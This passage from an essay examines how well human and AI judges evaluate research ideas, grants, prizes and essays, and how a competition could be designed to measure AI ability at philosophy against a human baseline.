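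The human baseline was fairly weak. Most of the researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas, so it was roughly typical. The AI system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and put forward those it ranked highest. As *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out, this compares one idea per person with the best of a large sample.

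The reviewers' scores were also noisy. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalysed the ratings of 98 of the ideas and estimated the reliability of an idea's average score at about 0.42, with a wide margin of error (0.11 to 0.61).

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

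| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures and ended up lower. When Si and colleagues treated each of the 181 reviews as independent, the human ideas came out significantly ahead on most measures. But several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about whether people or AI systems have better ideas. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, none of the final differences was significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

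### Why did the AI ideas fall?

Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that the experiments would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if its experiments worked, and admitted that this was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. In the first study, overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility.

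AI proposals could also get higher scores for expensive work that was never carried out. One plan was to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the answers by hand. Researchers dropped human evaluations in this way from six AI ideas and no human ideas. These changes explain only a small part of the gap, which was just as large without those six ideas.

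Some of the fall in the AI ideas' scores was probably due to chance in which ideas were chosen. In the full set of 49 ideas from each source, the AI ideas led by about 0.4 points on expected effectiveness. Among the ideas that researchers carried out, they led by about 1.2. If the reliability of those scores was 0.42, about 58 per cent of the extra 0.8 points was noise, and a new panel scoring the same ideas would have cut the AI lead by nearly half a point even if nobody had run the experiments. The AI ideas fell 1.83 points further than the human ones, so this noise leaves most of that difference unexplained.

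The later scores are still experts' opinions, though better informed. *IdeaScientist* (2026) notes that they also reflect both the quality of an idea and the skill of whoever carries it out. The people who worked on AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the human ideas. However, reviewers gave the two groups equal marks for code quality and almost equal marks for following the original idea, so poor execution is unlikely to explain the result.

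The early scores were almost useless for predicting which ideas would do well later. The correlation between early and later overall scores was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. But noise limited how high these correlations could be. Scores with a reliability of 0.42 can't be expected to correlate with anything at more than √0.42, or about 0.65, and the later scores were noisy too, so the practical limit was perhaps 0.5. With only 19 ideas in one group and 24 in the other, each correlation also has a standard error of more than 0.2. The data are consistent with no link or a modest one.

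### Have newer models closed the gap?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with human researchers using a current model. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each carried out 50 of their own ideas, and the best of the 50 beat the existing method. But the researchers found the best idea by running all of them and comparing their scores, which doesn't test whether anyone could have picked it beforehand.

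*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested that more directly. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read recent papers and proposed small experiments in sets of five. Before any experiment ran, each model ranked the experiments within each set and predicted whether each one would pass a threshold the model had chosen. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, even those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

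The auditors considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of these. So current models can produce plenty of worthwhile small experiments, but they were less good at picking out their own best ones. A model's top choice matched the auditors' favourite 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick, but taking the experiment the model wrote down first did about as well.

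Running every proposal is much better than following up only the favourites, and it cost only about $15 to $24 per set of five. But Kanke had no human baseline, and AI systems made all the judgements of value. Philosophy essays have no equivalent test because there is no experiment to run.

### Following up only the winners

Most attempts to check judges' scores against later outcomes follow only the entries that did well, because the others never got funded, published or noticed. This causes restriction of range, which means the scores are too similar to explain much of the difference in later outcomes, even if they would predict well across the whole field.

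Suppose that scores and later worth have a correlation of *ρ* among all entries, and that the relationship is linear with constant scatter. If the winners' scores have only a fraction *u* of the full standard deviation, the correlation among winners is

*ρu*/√(1 − *ρ*² + *ρ*²*u*²).

If scores are normally distributed, their standard deviation among the top tenth of entries is about 0.41 times that of the whole field. A correlation of 0.5 between scores and later results in the whole field would fall to about 0.23 among these winners. A follow-up of 20 winners would estimate that correlation with a standard error of about 0.24, so it could easily miss the correlation. This restriction of range also explains part of the weak link between review scores and citations among accepted conference papers.

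The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each grant application a percentile score, where lower is better, and mostly funds applications in order of score. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 and concluded that reviewers could recognise promising work. Research from grants that scored one standard deviation worse received about 15 per cent fewer citations, even after Li and Agha accounted for the applicant's record and institution.

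Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in output. A grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half only about 54 per cent of the time. Among grants with a perfect score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

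The two analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The average grant in the full data had 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15 per cent difference is about 44 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08. Fang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.09. An agency that funds thousands of grants can gain a lot from a link this weak, because small differences add up, but the link is almost no help in predicting whether a particular grant will succeed.

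Neither analysis measures how well reviewers can judge the full range of applications, because both leave out those the NIH rejected. If reviewers' opinions follow a normal distribution and predict citations equally well at every level, a correlation of 0.09 in the top fifth implies about 0.19 across all applications. If citations instead fall by the same amount with every percentile, the same correlation implies about 0.4. Nobody can check which estimate is closer, since most of the rejected projects were never funded.

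Li and Agha also found that scores predicted output best among the strongest proposals, and that the scores didn't help predict which grants would produce papers with few citations. In wine judging and at conferences, by contrast, judges were usually better at spotting weak entries than strong ones. One explanation is that the NIH had already rejected most of the weak proposals, so the data included few of them.

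### Film and book prizes against lasting reputation

Art can also be judged by whether people still admire it decades later. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, compared the films that won the Oscar for best picture from 1950 to 1980 with three lists of the greatest films, all published in the late 1990s. In 18 of the 31 years, the Oscar did not go to the film that later critics ranked highest. In 1952 it went to *The Greatest Show on Earth*, which is on none of the lists. *Singin' in the Rain*, which is on all three, wasn't nominated.

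Ginsburgh's conclusion that awards are bad predictors of lasting quality seems too harsh for the Oscars. The voters apparently picked the critics' eventual favourite in 13 years out of 31, or 42 per cent. With five nominees a year, a random choice among them would have been right at most 20 per cent of the time, and a random choice among all the year's films almost never. But the critics who made the lists knew which films had won, and an Oscar helps keep a film in circulation, so the awards may have influenced the lists.

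The Booker Prize, a British award for novels, did worse. Ginsburgh counted how many editions of each winning and shortlisted book appeared between 11 and 20 years after the prize. Only 3 of the 14 winners had more editions than every other book on their shortlist. The shortlists contained about five books each, so choosing winners at random would have produced about the same result. Publishers tend to advertise a Booker win, which should have helped the winners, so a bias against them in the measure is unlikely to explain the result.

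This comparison also has the restriction-of-range problem, because the shortlisted books had already beaten many others. Ginsburgh accepts that winners might have looked better next to ordinary novels. The result is therefore evidence against the jury's final choice, not against the shortlist. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013) conclude in *Nominees, winners, and losers* that organisers should choose about five nominees and reward them equally.

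### Prizes that change the outcome

When winners later do better than other entrants, the prize may be part of the cause, as it was for pianists at the Queen Elisabeth Competition. Books probably benefit in the same way. Econlib reports a study in which the typical book nominated for a prize was the main subject of 17 scholarly articles, while the typical book without a nomination was the main subject of none. Literature professors may like the same books as prize juries, or they may write about books because juries nominated them. An AI system that wins a famous prize will probably gain users and investment too, so its later popularity would not prove that the judges were right.

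Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing only funded grants, so all of them had the benefit of the money. But this also restricted the range of their scores, which can hide a real link between scores and later success. A study that includes losing entries has to separate the judges' foresight from the effects of winning. A lottery among good entries would help with this, because chance would then decide which of them got the benefits of winning.

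Winning can also lower a work's ratings. *Books rate more negatively after winning award, study finds* (2014) describes research by Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey, who matched 32 winners of prizes such as the Booker with 32 books that were shortlisted but lost. They used reader reviews from the website Goodreads. Ratings of the winners fell after the award, while ratings of the shortlisted books stayed fairly steady over the next two years, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Reading into reviews*.

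Kovács and Sharkey predicted how much each book's readers would like it. Science 2.0 reports that these predictions were equal for winners and losers before the award but lower for winners afterwards. This suggests that prizes attract people who wouldn't normally enjoy that kind of book. Chicago Booth quotes Sharkey as saying that the negative effect on ratings disappeared once the researchers accounted for changing tastes and growing popularity. Anyone judging the juries by later ratings would have wrongly concluded that they had picked the worse books.

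### When humans and AI judges agree

Agreement between two independent methods is weaker evidence than a later outcome, but it is available much sooner. *I've Solved Content Discovery!*, by the blogger philosophybear, describes using AI to judge a contest that people had already judged. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten had scored reviews of anything except books. Two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, scored 57 of these reviews by comparing them in pairs, with each review appearing first in half of its pairings.

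The models' average scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the readers' results. Four of the five finalists in the sample were in the models' top five, and the other came 19th. Random choices would do that well less than once in 10,000 tries. The sample contained none of the contest's overall winners, because they were too long or had been withdrawn. The models might also have seen the results during training, though philosophybear thinks this is unlikely and plans to test them on a contest that hasn't finished.

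The bigger problem is that the models and the readers may have the same tastes. If an essay's quality is *q* and its appeal to their shared tastes is *s*, the two scores are

readers: *q* + *s* + *e*₁,
models: *q* + *s* + *e*₂,

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are separate noise. If *q* and *s* are unrelated and each score has a variance of 1, the correlation between the scores is the variance of *q* plus the variance of *s*. A correlation of 0.76 could mean that quality accounts for 0.70 of the variation and shared taste for 0.06. It could also mean 0.10 for quality and 0.66 for taste, and the correlation alone can't tell these apart.

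Language models probably share human tastes, because they are trained on text that people wrote and answers that people preferred. Opus can evidently predict much of what this blog's readers like. When philosophybear told it to predict their votes instead of judging quality, its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the results. That was higher than the correlation for its quality judgments, though the improvement could be chance.

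AI judges also seem to share preferences. Kanke found that a model's ranking of its experiments agreed more with rankings by models from the same company than with those by other companies' models. The AI judges and auditors also ranked obvious experiments higher, which partly explains their agreement.

An AI judge that agrees with people on one task may not agree with them on another. In the first Stanford study, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given one accepted and one rejected paper, it picked the accepted one 71 per cent of the time. On the new research ideas, it matched the experts' judgments only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Si and colleagues warn that even an AI judge that agreed with experts more than they agree with each other might be relying on features unrelated to quality.

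One of philosophybear's suggestions is to compare the models with 10 to 20 people whose judgement the blog's readers would trust more than their own. If the models agreed with that group more than the readers did, that would be some evidence that the models had detected quality the readers missed. But the agreement could also come from shared taste, so a later outcome that doesn't depend on taste would be more convincing.

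## How should a competition be designed if it is to measure AI ability?

Most problems with judging can be at least partly fixed. Few prizes use many of the available fixes, because a prize only has to pick a winner that people will accept. A contest meant to measure an AI system has to estimate how good the system's work usually is, so its organisers should use their judges' time differently.

Suppose they can afford 240 readings, half of them of AI essays and half of human ones, and want to know which group is better on average. As in the earlier examples, quality has a standard deviation of 6 points and one judge's noise a standard deviation of 8.4. With *n* essays in each group and *k* judges per essay, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

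√(2(36 + 70.6/*k*)/*n*).

| Judges per essay | Essays in each group | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 10 | 2.9 |

To measure how good an AI system is, organisers should collect more essays and have fewer judges read each one, although this means people have to write more essays too. If the aim is instead to find the best essay, many judges should read each one.

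### What to build in

| Feature | What goes wrong without it | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Human essays on the same questions, with the authors' hours and qualifications stated | The AI beats only other AI entries, or people in a hurry | A comparison with a known standard |
| A published score for every entry | People hear only about the best result | An estimate of typical quality |
| Hidden repeats of some essays | Nobody knows how noisy each judge is | A measured noise floor |
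| A second, independent panel | The result may depend on who judged | An estimate of how much would recur |
| A cap on entries and a log of every draft | Entrants submit their luckiest draft | A way to separate ability from selection |
| Records of human help | The AI gets credit for a person's ideas | An estimate of what the AI can do alone |
| Planted essays that are polished but flawed | Judges may be rewarding polish | A measure of how much polish counts |

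Trimmed means and judge audits still help against favouritism, but they do nothing about a weakness that all the judges share.

Organisers should also set the questions themselves, after entrants have finalised their systems. Otherwise the contest measures how well a system does on topics its user already knew it could handle.

A cap on entries doesn't limit the number of drafts behind each entry, so the simplest solution is for the organisers to run each system on the new questions themselves and accept its first answer.

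Records of human help show what a person did, but not how much difference it made. To find out, organisers could have different judges score the model's first draft, the draft the person chose and the final edited version. If these averaged 62, 68 and 75, choosing added 6 points and editing added 7. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) treats prompting, reading and revising as part of philosophical thinking, not just ways of expressing it. If that is right, organisers can't use a log to neatly divide the credit for an idea. But someone who wants to know how well a system does without a skilled user only needs its score with a standard prompt and no editing.

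If organisers compare a planted essay that is plain and sound with one that is polished and flawed, they can't separate the effect of the polish from the effect of the flaw. It would be better to write each argument in four versions, covering every combination of plain or polished and sound or flawed, and to show each judge at most one version of any argument. The organisers could then see how many points judges take off for the flaw and how many they add for the polish. If judges add more for the polish than they take off for the flaw, the contest is rewarding polish over sound argument.

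The planted flaws have to be ones experts can confirm beforehand, such as a circular step or a misdescribed source, so planted essays can't show whether judges recognise a shallow thesis. Judges would also have to agree to the method in advance, which might make them read more suspiciously.

### What one design would cost

Suppose the organisers set 40 questions, and a human philosopher and an AI system each write one essay on every question. Twenty judges share the work, and each essay takes a judge 45 minutes to read and score.

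| Part of the contest | Readings | Judge-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80 essays, three judges each | 240 | 180 |
| A second panel of three for 20 of those essays | 60 | 45 |
| Five planted arguments in four versions, three judges each | 60 | 45 |
| Two hidden repeats for each judge | 40 | 30 |
| Total | 400 | 300 |

Each judge would read 20 essays in 15 hours. At $100 an hour, the judging would cost $30,000, nearly three times the AI Philosophy Competition's total prize money of $11,000.

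The human baseline would cost more than the judging. If each philosopher spent 20 hours on an essay, the 40 essays would take 800 hours and cost $80,000 at the same rate. Organisers could save most of this by using unpublished drafts, but their authors would have chosen their own topics and might have spent months on the drafts.

On that budget, the contest could detect an average difference of about 3.4 points between the AI and human essays. If the AI led by that much, its average essay would be better than about 71 per cent of the human ones. The planted essays would measure the effect of polish to within about 4 points, which is roughly the size of padding's effect on peer reviews, so they could reveal a serious problem but not a small one.

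The hidden repeats are the first thing to cut, because judges may recognise a repeated essay and the second panel already gives a rougher measure of the noise.

### Blind comparisons with professionals

OpenAI has run a test with several of these features. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared AI systems' work with that of human experts on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. One task was to produce a profit-and-loss report for a music tour. The tasks took human experts 404 minutes on average, so readers know how much effort the human baseline represents. The graders didn't know who or what had done each piece of work, though they could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally named itself.

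Two graders agreed about 71 per cent of the time, with partial credit when one of them called a tie, but much of that agreement could be chance. If there were no ties and graders preferred the AI's work half the time, they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, and 71 per cent would be about 42 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If they preferred the human work 70 per cent of the time, chance agreement would rise to 58 per cent, and 71 per cent would be only about 31 per cent of the way. Professionals judging practical work therefore seem to agree about as well as journal reviewers do, or slightly better.

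The AI systems have improved quickly. In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of comparisons with human work. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 per cent, GPT-5.4 83.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 per cent. With 220 tasks, each figure could have a standard error of up to about 2.5 points, so the gap between the two GPT models is weak evidence of which is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a newer model, gives no GDPval score. When AI wins or ties most comparisons, the test is still useful for comparing AI with people, but it has less room to separate the best models. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest using a stronger model's work as the standard instead of human work.

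A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they rated it bad or catastrophic about 29 per cent of the time, including roughly 3 per cent catastrophic. In another 23 per cent of the ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. An AI system that usually beats professionals but occasionally gives dangerous advice might be less useful than its win rate suggests, so judges should record how serious each failure is.

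GDPval mostly doesn't test whether an AI system can work out what the question is, as a philosopher or a safety researcher has to. Its tasks come with precise instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed some of the context.

Grading is also expensive. The researchers took three answers from each model on every task and had three people grade each one, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86. At that rate, grading one model by itself would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000, though graders could save time by ranking several models' work at once.

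### Effort on the AI's side

Organisers should state how much work went into both the AI and human entries. In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues compared passages by trained writers with AI passages in the styles of established authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the trained writers' passages when the models had only a prompt. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's own books, the experts preferred the AI's passages.

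A contest with only the prompted models would have led to the wrong conclusion that AI couldn't match these writers at the task. Part of the change may have come from removing the habits that let experts recognise AI prose, so it could reflect less prejudice as well as better writing. Imitating an author is also easier than inventing a style worth imitating. Still, a poor result for an AI system shows only what it can do with the preparation it received, so organisers should have each system prepared by people who know how to get the best from it.

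### Ranking an AI idea against an encyclopedia

Jacob Pfau proposed a much cheaper test for philosophy in *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. He planned to recruit three judges in late 2025, each with a philosophy degree or studying for one. They would read short summaries of four ideas, three from the respected online Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and one original idea from an AI, and rank them by how impressed they would be if a peer had come up with them. The AI would pass if at least two judges ranked its idea above last place.

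Using established ideas as the baseline is clever because it takes almost no resources and sets a high standard. Summaries also reduce the influence of style. But the pass rule is very lenient. If the AI's ideas were as good as the encyclopedia's, each AI idea would have a 75 per cent chance of avoiding last place, and the AI would have about an 84 per cent chance of passing the test.

Even much worse ideas could pass. Pfau estimated that an AI idea with a one in four chance of beating any given encyclopedia idea would pass about 60 per cent of the time. He said this was probably too high, and it is, because the calculation treats the three comparisons as independent even though the same AI idea appears in all of them. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the chance is about 44 per cent, which is still high for ideas that usually lose. Pfau would also choose the AI ideas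 he thought most likely to succeed, so a pass would partly reflect his taste.

After Pfau warned traders about the noise in November 2025, the market put the chance of a pass at 19 per cent. He doesn't seem to have published a write-up of the results. With only three judges, neither a pass nor a fail would be strong evidence of how good AI is at philosophy. The same design with 30 judges and AI ideas picked at random would be far more informative.

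### Giving judges less to decide

Judging would be cheaper and perhaps more reliable if judges answered easier questions. One option is to ask them which of two essays is better, as GDPval does. Judges then don't have to agree on what a score of 70 means, and a harsh judge's comparisons count the same as a generous judge's.

However, a judge must read two essays to give one verdict, and that verdict doesn't show how much better the preferred essay is. With the same noise as before, a judge would prefer the better of two essays 6 points apart only about 69 per cent of the time. Comparisons also can't show whether either essay is any good. Organisers can fix this by including a few essays of known standard, such as papers that good journals have accepted but not yet published.

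A competition can also break quality into many small questions. Will Penman set up a $1,000 contest for essays about AI safety and Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, with a rubric of 176 yes-or-no items scored by software. Penman wanted to find out how much a skilled user can add to what a model produces without help. At one point, the 23 essays that models had written for comparison had together met 92 of the items, while about 200 submissions from some 60 entrants had together met those 92 and 46 more.

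The second group had almost nine times as many essays, which may be why the entrants appear to have added a lot. An item that only 3 per cent of essays meet has a 50 per cent chance of turning up at least once in 23 essays and a 99.8 per cent chance in 200. It would be fairer to compare the average number of items met per essay.

A detailed rubric makes scores more repeatable, but it can't reward a good idea that the rubric's author didn't think of. Entrants could submit a new version every 20 hours, which let them learn what the scoring software rewards. One reader of Penman's announcement suggested a good check: rank a random sample of the essays by hand, without looking at their scores, and compare that ranking with the ranking by score.

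Organizers can also ask judges to rule only on specific alleged mistakes. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this critique-resilient benchmarking and counts an answer as correct if no critic can convincingly show that it is wrong.

The procedure starts with one model writing a question and its own answer. If a second model finds a real fault in either, the researchers drop the question. Otherwise the second model answers it, and the first either accepts the answer or claims it contains a particular error, for example by giving a counterexample or pointing to a step that doesn't follow. The two models can debate this claim before other models vote on it. People rule on the claim only if the vote isn't unanimous.

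Marro and colleagues tried this on eight models with 352 mathematics questions and 2,464 answers. This took about 90 hours of human work, or roughly two minutes per answer. The scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' results on established mathematics tests. That is encouraging, but the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, so ranking them roughly correctly was fairly easy. More surprisingly, the ranking barely changed when a weak model such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators, which suggests that checking a specific error is much easier than solving the problem.

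The method depends on bad answers having faults that someone can point to. Marro and colleagues say it is an open question whether it would work for ethics or creative writing, and an answer that survives today's critics might not survive better ones. In a philosophy contest, it could catch a misquoted source or a contradiction, but a critic can't show that an essay is dull by giving a counterexample. An essay could also survive by being vague. Critics can object that an answer omits steps needed to check it, which works in mathematics, but philosophers often disagree about whether a difficult passage is obscure or deep.

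AI critics would probably work best as a first stage. They could search every essay for specific errors, and people could rule on the disputed ones. The judges could then be given a list of confirmed errors and focus on originality and importance.

### Can AI judges share the work?

An AI judge can read thousands of essays cheaply, so it would be useful if it judged as well as people do. On GDPval, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, close to the 71 per cent rate at which the experts agreed with each other. But the grader was based on GPT-5, and it agreed with people less when it graded the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that models often favour their own answers, and they still recommend using human experts as graders.

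AI judges seem to do worse on fiction. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum and had five recent models write 100 more. People and an AI judge rated all 200 from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without being told where the stories came from.

| Quality | Human ratings of human and AI stories | AI ratings of human and AI stories |
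|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 and 3.18 | 4.20 and 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 and 3.63 | 4.43 and 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 and 3.07 | 4.77 and 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 and 3.27 | 4.90 and 5.00 |

People's ratings of the two groups didn't differ significantly on any of these four qualities, but the AI judge significantly favoured the AI stories on all of them. It gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity, so its scores couldn't be used to choose the most creative of them.

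For the stories written by people, the AI judge's creativity ratings had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.23 with human ratings, and its surprise ratings had a correlation of only 0.01. A tau of 0.23 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of roughly 0.35, weak but similar to the agreement between two wine judges. The study used only one AI judge, an open-source model, which rated stories instead of comparing them. The Claude models that compared blog reviews in pairs matched readers much better, with a correlation of 0.76. Comparing stories in pairs would at least stop a judge from giving them all full marks.

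AI judges also agree with each other fairly well. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small models from different companies gave the same verdict on GDPval work 72 to 77 per cent of the time, although shared preferences could explain some of the agreement.

Organisers can benefit from an AI judge without trusting it, as long as people score a random sample of the same essays. Suppose an AI judge scores a very large number of one system's essays, and people score *n* of them. The sample shows how the AI judge's scores relate to people's, and the organisers can use this to estimate the average score that people would have given to all the essays. The variance of that estimate is about

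*σ*²(1 − *ρ*²)/*n*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the human scores and *ρ* is their correlation with the AI's scores. With a correlation of 0.76, using the AI judge is as good as having people score about 2.4 times as many essays. With a correlation of 0.35, it is only as good as having them score 14 per cent more.

The organisers would have to make this correction separately for AI and human essays, because the AI judge may be biased towards one group. The method also helps mostly with AI essays, because extra ones cost almost nothing to produce. It only predicts human judgements, so if the human judges are too easily impressed by polish, the corrected scores will also overrate polished essays.

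### What the AI Philosophy Competition can show

The AI Philosophy Competition has some of these features, including capped submissions, methodology reports and a large panel of expert philosophers. Its results should show whether people working with the models of autumn 2026 could produce at least one essay that the panel thinks is good. They should also show which methods worked, especially if the organisers publish the reports.

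A poor winning entry would be more informative about AI ability than most failures, because entrants could choose their topics, guide the models and discard any number of drafts, all of which should help. Suppose a model produces an excellent essay once in 1,000 attempts and the entrants generate 2,000 drafts between them. There is then about an 86 per cent chance that at least one is excellent. If the judges think even the best entries are poor, excellent essays are probably rarer than one in 1,000, or the entrants couldn't recognise them. $3,000 may also have been too little to attract people who could have done better.

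A good winning entry would leave more questions open, because the competition has no human baseline and entrants pick the best of their own drafts. The methodology reports may give the number of drafts and describe what the person contributed, but their accuracy depends on the entrant's memory and honesty. The published rules include no test of whether polished writing misled the judges.

The organisers could still fix some of this before they announce the results in late January. They could publish every essay's score, the number of entries that used each model, and average scores by topic. The topic averages would help show whether the technical leaning that Leiter Reports noticed in the panel affected the results.

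If the judges agreed, the organisers could add ten unlabelled human essays. At three readings each, that would take about 22 hours, or less than two hours per judge if twelve shared the work. Ten essays would provide only a rough baseline, but a much better one than the judges' memories of papers they have refereed.

The organisers could fairly reply that they are trying more to inform philosophers than to measure precisely. Many philosophers have seen only a chatbot's casual answers or a student's AI-written homework. If they can read the best essays that motivated people got from current models, they will learn something they couldn't learn from a win rate, and they won't have to accept the judges' ranking.

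This is a good defence of holding the competition, and it makes the lack of a human baseline less important, since philosophers know what human philosophy looks like. But readers who see only the three winners won't know how good the other essays were, and good prose can mislead them as it can mislead a judge. Publishing all the essays, or a random sample if some entrants object, would inform philosophers better and take almost no extra work.
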